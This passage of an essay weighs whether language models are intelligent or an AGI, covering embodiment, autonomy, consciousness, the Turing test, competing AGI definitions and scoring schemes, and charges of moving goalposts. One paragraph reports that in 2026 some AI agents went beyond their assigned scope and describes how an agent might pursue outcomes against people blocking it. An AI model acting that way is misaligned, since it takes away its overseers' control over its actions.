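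None of the later claims was invented to save the earlier ones. Jefferson asked for a sonnet in 1949. *The Paris Review* quoted Picasso in 1964 as calling computers useless because they "can only give you answers". Boden had described transforming by 1990, and Hassabis asked for a new game while the best language models still struggled with school mathematics. The claim about theorems was already false of computers in general, since in 1996 a theorem-proving program had settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s.

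But an old distinction can become popular only when people need it. In August 2025, after two AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quoted a mathematician who answered the suggestion that AI would replace her profession by saying she was still waiting for the proof. In June 2026, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* quoted experts on what would remain for people. One said that the models lack "broader agendas". The historian Rodrigo Ochigame thought mathematicians might put more emphasis on choosing research directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas are deep. He was predicting how a job would change, which is a weaker claim than that machines can't do these things.

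The evidence against the claim about questions is thin. Some questions in the October manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, a specific question within an existing theory falls far short of a new theory. None of the results described here changed the rules of a field as the new geometries did. Very few people have done that either, so it can't separate models from people in general.

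The economist Dani Rodrik gave up his own version of the claim in an essay that Social Europe published in 2026. He had taken comfort in believing that "AI could execute, but we humans would imagine". Then his chatbot began to suggest different ways of framing his questions and connections with his other projects. When he asked how an American president should respond to a shortage of carers, and then asked for ideas that ignored political realities, it proposed drafting young people to look after the old and turning empty offices and malls into "care districts". It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh out loud.

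Rodrik was the only judge, and at least one of the ideas was not new. Until 2011, young men in Germany could do care work instead of military service, and many did. But his old view was about imagination, and he would presumably have called a student imaginative for giving the same answers. He now argues that people should limit their use of AI so they don't lose the understanding that comes from doing intellectual work themselves. This argument doesn't assume that AI's imagination has limits.

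## Body, goals of one's own, and experience

A language model could pass every test described so far, and some people would still deny that it is intelligent, on the grounds that it has no body, no goals of its own or no experience. Each of these objections can mean several things. Some people might define intelligence as requiring a body, so that a system without one isn't intelligent however well it performs. Others might hold that intelligence can't develop without a body. Still others think that having a body is a separate matter from intelligence, and that we care about it for different reasons. Test scores can count against the claim about development, but not against a definition.

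### Thinking with a body

The case for a body usually runs like this:

1. To think about the world, a system needs some connection between its symbols and the things they stand for.
2. Only sensing and acting with a body can make that connection.
3. Language models don't sense or act with a body.
4. So they don't think about the world.

The premise that models have no body no longer holds if developers build them into robots. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes models trained on the camera images and movements of real robots, and calls them a real advance. But it also states a stronger view, that physical limits, the energy needed to stay alive, and the link between sensing and moving are part of intelligence itself. Under that view, a robot that gets its power from an outlet might still not qualify as intelligent.

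Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that symbols must be connected to things, which they call grounding, but that a digital environment can provide this connection without a body. An agent that misunderstands what a command does can learn from its mistake when its program crashes, much as a child learns from dropping a cup. They imagine an agent that has to earn money online by working out what it could sell, such as fixes to other people's code, and comparing what each method earns. A human helper transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the agent.

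They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. This argument depends on their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

Other critics of the argument point to minds that manage without a working body. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say we would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this didn't make him any less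 intelligent.

Stephen Hawking is a poor example of a mind without a body. Will Conner, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that Hawking did have a body. He had also learned to walk and talk long before he became ill, at about 21. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that infants first learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that abstract reasoning builds on this later. A brain in a vat, if it came from a person, would also have developed in a body. Such cases show that someone who already has a mind can go on thinking while hardly moving, but not that a mind could form that way.

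The alien escapes this objection, since we can suppose that it never had a body. Our willingness to call it intelligent suggests that a body isn't part of what we mean by the word, but doesn't show whether such an alien could exist. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, are better evidence. Some never crawl or walk, yet they typically develop normal intelligence, so thinking doesn't need much movement to develop. But they can still see, hear and feel, and no person has ever learned to think from text alone.

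Language models may be the first systems to develop intelligence, or something close to it, without a body. If intelligence can't develop without a body, it's hard to explain how they prove new theorems. A defender of that view, such as a follower of Dreyfus, can answer that people with bodies wrote the training text, so the models depend on bodies indirectly. That may well be true, but it would mean that a system can get much of the benefit of a body without having one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes what seems the most defensible position, that we can't understand human intelligence without considering the body but shouldn't tie intelligence in general to one.

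### Chess and chess pieces

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that moving and perceiving are harder for machines than reasoning. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

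Moravec's explanation was evolution. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both efficiently, and we don't notice how hard they are because everyone can do them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought we weren't very good at it.

This observation is called Moravec's paradox, and many AI researchers repeat it as fact. Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) objects in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it. He thinks that it reflects which problems researchers consider worth working on, that it doesn't predict which tasks will be hard for AI next, and that the evolutionary explanation for it is dubious. Researchers' choice of problems could produce such a pattern, because few of them write about tasks that are easy for both people and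 machines, or hopeless for both, so we mostly hear about tasks where the two differ.

Moravec's predictions support Narayanan's doubts. He expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. He also classed common sense with perception as hard for machines, and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense, but not the physical skills needed to cook. Moravec thought robots mainly lacked computing power, but a single modern AI chip exceeds his estimate for a whole brain, the equivalent of ten trillion operations a second. A lack of data is now a more likely obstacle, because people have written trillions of words but have hardly ever recorded the forces in their fingers as they pick up a can.

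The gap he described is still there in 2026, though it is uneven. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. It also quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who says that picking up a Coke can may turn out to be very difficult. According to Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the best systems succeed at almost 90% of the tasks in one simulated benchmark but only 12.4% in another, a set of 1,000 household tasks.

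Language models have also begun to control robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. The article adds that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

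The clumsiness of robots is good evidence that machines lack the human capacity for skilled movement, but it is no evidence that thinking depends on that capacity. Machines learned to play chess before they learned to handle the pieces, and the order should have been the reverse if reasoning had to be built on skilled movement.

### Acting only when asked

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted as people do. Critics such as Conner think this may disqualify them:

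1. A generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them.
2. Language models pursue only the goals that people give them.
3. So language models aren't generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues reject the first premise. They compare models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately, but only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than intelligence. Conner replies that they only assert this. He has a point, because an oracle can rely on the questioner to notice when the situation has changed and a new question is needed.

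The dispute is easier to follow if we separate starting a task, choosing how to do it, and having goals of one's own. Starting a task without being asked is trivial, since a thermostat does it when it turns on the heating, and software can run a model every morning to check the news. Someone who waits to be asked can still have goals, like a plumber who comes only when called.

Choosing the means to a goal takes more intelligence, and models do it routinely. An agent that has to fix a bug may decide to write a test first, which gives it a smaller goal that nobody mentioned. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary agent chooses its whole business this way. If "forming new goals" means forming goals like these, the second premise is false.

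The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that the goals of living things typically come from within, whereas people impose goals on AI systems. An animal looks for food because it will die otherwise. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal, and that creating new goals is a feature of human beings, not of intelligence. They count motivation as part of intelligence, but they accept a goal that someone else has assigned.

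It's hard to say what makes a goal one's own. Moravec imagined a robot with a "pleasure" program that would strengthen whatever choices had led to a well-charged battery. Its designers would have chosen that goal for it, but people don't choose their hunger either, since it evolved. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, people have very few goals of their own. Seth could reply that an animal's existence depends on reaching its goals, though he allows that a robot might also have a real need to maintain its energy and structure, even if that need isn't biological.

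In 2026 developers reported that some of their agents had gone beyond their assigned scope. This shows that a system that starts only when prompted can still do things it wasn't asked to do. It doesn't show that the agents had goals of their own, because they may have overstepped their limits in pursuit of the assigned goal. Better evidence would be an agent that pursued the same outcome whatever its task, tried other methods when people blocked the first ones, and abandoned its assignment to achieve that outcome. Moravec expected machines to gradually develop purposes of their own as they made more decisions for themselves. Letting machines choose how to carry out a task could make such purposes easier to notice, but it isn't obvious why it would create them.

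### Whether anything has to be alive to feel

Seth doesn't deny that AI can be intelligent. Intelligence, in his view, is about what a system does, whereas a system is conscious if there is something it is like to *be* that system. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Its main rival is computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. His case against the rival view goes roughly as follows:

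1. An AI on an ordinary digital computer can be conscious only if the right computation is enough for consciousness.
2. The main reason to think so is that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as we separate software from hardware.
3. In a living brain we probably can't. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from the waste products of their own metabolism.
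4. So we have little reason to think that computation is enough.

He also argues that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells work to maintain themselves, so he sees no clear line between staying alive and having a mind. He admits that he may be wrong, and he allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense, even if it weren't carbon-based.

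Functionalists often rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before, and it seems unlikely that their experience would fade while they went on describing it. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth answers that no such part could exist, because neurons clear their own waste and a perfect substitute would therefore need a metabolism too.

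This answer may be too strict. Brains can lose cells and run fevers without becoming unconscious, so an approximate copy might be enough. Two things that are inseparable in animals may also be separable elsewhere. A bird's feathers keep it warm and help it fly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Seth still has to show that metabolism contributes to experience itself, and isn't just how evolution happened to build a system that has it. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

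Seth also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the functionalist reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain would really feel depends on whether experience is more like rain or more like addition, and neither example shows which. Seth accepts that a simulated brain would be conscious if computation is enough for consciousness, but that is the point in dispute.

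As with Searle's Chinese room, no benchmark can settle this, because both sides agree that a system might do everything we do without feeling anything. This is a strength in one respect, since he doesn't have to change his claim whenever a model improves. He can also explain why impressive performance misleads us. He observes that AlphaFold is built rather like a language model, but nobody seems to think it is conscious, because it predicts the shapes of proteins instead of talking.

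The weakness of Seth's claim is that nothing models do supports it, and he says we have no reliable test for consciousness beyond people and perhaps some other animals. Part of his theory can still be tested in living things. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy. If experiments confirmed this, the link between metabolism and consciousness would look stronger, but it would still be difficult to draw conclusions about machines. Every system we know to be conscious is alive, but life may not be necessary for consciousness, just as Ma and Narayanan say a body may not be necessary for intelligence.

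Benchmarks become relevant again if someone claims that an ability *requires* consciousness. Seth says that quick adaptation to new situations and learning from little data seem closely connected with consciousness in people. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Anyone who thinks this requires consciousness must now either give up that claim or accept that Astra is conscious, and Astra's score isn't enough to decide between the two.

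## What counts as general intelligence

Even if intelligence needs neither a body nor experience, a definition of it still has to specify which abilities it requires, how strong each one must be, and whom to compare a machine with. Definitions of AGI differ on all three, so the same model can count as an AGI by one definition and fall far short by another.

### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. In his first version, a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator, and a machine then takes the man's place. Turing didn't define intelligence, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in a comment on Daily Nous that Turing's paper hardly uses the word after the title. Turing set no pass mark either, but he predicted that in about fifty years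 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

Most researchers now use a simpler version of the Turing test, in which a person and a machine both try to seem human. Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 students and 158 online workers in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which one was the person. The machines included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

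| System | Interrogators took it for the person | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. When given a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed by that standard, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person significantly more often than they picked the real people.

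The persona was a set of instructions to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off full stops, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without these instructions, so the rise from 36% to 73% came from how it presented itself. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game. But the median game had only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they often had little besides style to judge by.

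Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. They were right 64% of the time with GPT-4.5, even when it wasn't given a persona, and 77% of the time with ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human.

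### A score over every possible environment

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, an AGI must have some self-understanding and self-control, and must learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

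Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed definitions by psychologists and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their example of a narrow system was Deep Blue, which would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Kasparov would still play well. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

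The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment that responds to those actions and gives rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
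- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

One of their environments is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. The formula multiplies the agent's expected winnings in each environment by a weight and adds up the results.

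Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, we expect 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring success across many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. The choice of weights matters because an agent gets most of its score from very simple worlds, and its performance there may be a poor guide to how it would do in ours.

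Nobody can use the formula to score a real system, because no program can calculate K exactly. It also has no human baseline or pass mark, so by this definition one agent can be more intelligent than another, but neither can "reach" general intelligence.

### Valuable work and skilled adults

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answers questions doesn't qualify, however good its answers, and neither does one that only matches human performance. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the economy. Much paid work is physical, so a system might need good robots to qualify. If machines made some kind of work so cheap that hardly anyone paid for it, that work would count for less.

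In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, separated how well a system performs from how general it is. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their requirement for a general system, which is to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels:

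- *Competent* systems perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
- *Expert* systems reach the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso* systems reach the 99th.
- *Superhuman* systems outperform everyone.

AlphaGo was a virtuoso at a narrow task. The chatbots of 2024 were general but reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this classification makes generality all-or-nothing and proposed adding five levels of breadth.

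A *skilled* adult is someone who has the skill in question, so a system has to match typical translators at translation and typical accountants at accounting. No one person can do that across most tasks. A "competent" AGI would therefore be far more capable than any one person, although the word suggests ordinary ability.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) returned to comparing a machine with one person. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten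 abilities is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to be an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
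| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The memory questions are easy for people, such as how a novel draft they were shown the day before ends. Neither model could store new information this way, so both scored zero. GPT-5 did have some working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind during a task.

Equal weights produce some odd comparisons. Speed counts as much as mathematics. Theory of mind is worth two points out of 100 and planning one, both within on-the-spot reasoning, so the whole argument over whether models can plan or understand other people concerns three points, and GPT-5 got all of them. One of the sample questions, about Mary and the mouldy crisps, had been public since 2024.

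The human standard is also partly hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with people. The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would get both wrong, so a score of 100 seems to require more than the paper's definition does.

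### An average or a minimum

How to combine the ten scores is a separate choice. Suppose system A scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storing memories, while system B scores 60% on all ten.

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (multiply all ten, then take the tenth root) | 0% | 60% |
| Minimum | 0% | 60% |

If the pass mark is an average of 80%, A passes and B fails, but the results are reversed if a system needs at least 50% on every ability. When the pass mark is 100%, as it is for Hendrycks and colleagues, the same systems pass under either rule, because a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% on every ability. The choice of rule still has a large effect on how close a system seems to passing.

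Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that high scores can hide such gaps in an ordinary average. He calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to much stricter ones that low scores pull down further, and then averages those. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. These figures are less solid than they look because they depend on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the stricter averages zero too, so he replaces each zero with a millionth. Using a thousandth instead would roughly double the 16% that he reports as GPT-5's geometric mean, and no property of the model determines which value to use.

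The case of Henry Molaison, a patient with amnesia, is evidence against judging general intelligence by the lowest score across abilities. After his operation, he would have scored close to zero on storing new memories, yet he had an above-average IQ, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. A system that scores zero in one ability may be unable to hold most jobs without help, but it could still be intelligent.

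An average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two models can have the same mean score even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They recommend measuring how broadly and reliably a model performs as tasks get harder, instead of trying to measure its intelligence.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework that avoids a single score. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They want to give unpublished tests of each faculty to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions as the machine. They would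 then report the percentage of these people the machine beats on each faculty. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, because much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lacks good tests.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This understates the achievement, because well under half of people are above the median on all ten. The share would be about one in 1,000 if the faculties were unrelated, but it is higher because they are related.

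Burnell and colleagues would also test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. That could change whether a system is judged to have memory, since a harness can save notes and retrieve them the next day. Reynolds regards such methods as faking persistence. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has the awkward implication that a better harness makes a model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

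### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes in *Nature* that February. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and people are the clearest example of what is sufficient.
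2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
3. Language models give us more of this evidence than we ask of any individual person.
4. The things that models lack are not necessary for general intelligence.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

For the third premise, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes achieving gold-medal results at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it. They think the best models have reached the first two.

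For the fourth premise, they argue that an intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain, surpass people, or have a body or goals of its own. They also don't count invented facts against language models, since people confidently state false memories too.

The second and third premises are weakest when combined. We can credit a person with general intelligence after a short conversation because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who solves olympiad problems can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Even if a behavioural test is equally fair to a person and a model, we can learn less from it about the model's other abilities, so we have good reason to ask for more evidence from machines.

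### Lookup tables, pigeons and known mechanisms

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects that intelligence can't consist in behaviour. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that just looked up the replies would behave well but wouldn't be intelligent, although the people who wrote the table might be. Maudlin accepts that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe but says this doesn't matter, because his point is about what "intelligence" means. Ned Block made a similar argument in 1981.

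He is right about that, and anyone who *defines* intelligence as good behaviour has to answer him. But Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence instead, and then the size of the table matters. No table of that size exists, so when a real system solves a new problem, we can rule out that it looked up the answer in one. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large, and cites language models as proof, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

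His second argument is stronger. In a grocery store we can tell at a glance that something is a fruit, but we should look more closely if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. How a system came about is part of the evidence, so it isn't prejudice to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a machine.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a related charge of circularity. He argues that engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought, so those signs can't prove that the models think. This is a good reason to distrust friendly conversation as evidence of thought. It has less force for a program that runs or a proof that holds up, because looking like a proof doesn't make something correct. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to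 distinguish from one that can.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison with people is unequal because we know that models work by statistical prediction of tokens, but not how human minds produce behaviour. He argues that since prediction already explains what a model does, we don't need to suppose that the model is intelligent. He would accept behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain as evidence of intelligence.

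It is hard to see how any computer could meet Vannacci's standard, because a computer's operations always account for its output, although he says that AGI isn't impossible in principle. By the same reasoning, a complete account of neurons would presumably remove the need to invoke intelligence to explain what people do. "Token prediction" also explains very little about why a model got one proof right and another wrong. Leon Bergen, one of the authors Vannacci was answering, said that we have built highly capable systems without understanding why we succeeded.

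Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, models often gave the same final ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement while the models gave confident answers.

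The news study is a warning against relying on final answers. But the difference it found was in behaviour, namely how confident the models were, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them. The three authors also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast is disputed, and companies can be slow to use a capable system for many reasons.

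### A lowered bar and a changing definition

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people have since redefined it as high scores on familiar tests or the ability to do economically useful work. Marcus, at least, has been consistent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his 2022 definition, which already required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's.

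Their history is only partly right. Goertzel's book did require a system to learn to solve new kinds of problem. But in 1997 Gubrud wrote about AI doing human jobs, so the practical definition is at least as old as the cognitive one. Legg and Hutter, whom they cite for the original meaning, proposed a scale with no threshold, so there was no threshold to lower.

Other critics think the *Nature* article changes its definition partway through. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that the article starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Later, in response to critics who say that some of those tasks involve moving and acting in the world, it calls the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias, even though its starting definition was about human abilities. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026)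 similarly objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling one's muscles isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows exceptions. Story's objection still matters, because the definition in the first premise requires only *sufficient* breadth and depth. A model that can't store memories might meet that definition but fail the stricter one, since remembering what happened yesterday is clearly a cognitive task and many others depend on it. The argument is fairly convincing for the weaker definition, but most people expect more than that when they read that AGI has arrived.

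### Astra and the people with a stake in the answer

Business Standard notes that OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested, however, that people might later date AGI to the model's release in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March, before Astra's release, that he thought AGI had effectively arrived. ARC Prize didn't accept Astra's near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI.

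OpenAI's published results don't show that Astra meets the definition in the company's charter. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with many steps. Without human scores on the same tests, we can't say whether Astra outperforms people, and even perfect scores would cover only work done on a computer. Brockman's remark fits better with a definition based on learning new tasks, such as the one in Goertzel's book.

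Two weeks later, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed several people who had used the term long before the current companies did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put into words. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

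Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, said a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from much less reading. Chen and colleagues had already rejected that requirement, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

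Companies have also tied contract terms to the label. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profits, with no reference to mental capacities. In October 2025 the companies announced that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.

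OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they would want outsiders to decide. A remark like Brockman's would not have been enough to trigger the clause. But the announcement didn't include a test for the panel to apply, so experts with different definitions could have examined the same model and disagreed about whether the payments should end.

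## Whether the goalposts were moved

People often accuse critics of AI of moving the goalposts when they ask for something harder after a model passes a test. This loose usage would cover every improvement to every test. On a stricter definition, people move the goalposts when they replace a test after a machine has passed it, without a reason they could have given beforehand. Anyone making the charge needs evidence of both the timing and the lack of such a reason, for a particular person or group.

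### What resembles moving the goalposts

Researchers who change a test may be correcting a bad one. This is more plausible if they would have made the change even if the models had failed. Kosinski believed that models had a theory of mind, yet he made his false-belief test harder for them by adding stories in which the character's belief is true. The Apple researchers doubted that models could reason, yet they dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, which removed some of the models' failures. These changes don't look like evasions, because they didn't favour the views of the people who made them.

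The goalposts may also seem to move because different people hold different standards. Jefferson demanded a sonnet in 1949, and Levesque proposed pronoun puzzles in 2011. Someone who had only asked for a sonnet had no claim to retract when a computer won at chess. Suppose ten critics each name one test, and machines pass one test a year. Reporters will tend to quote the critics whose tests machines haven't yet passed, so readers would see "the critics" make a new demand every year, although none of the ten had changed their mind.

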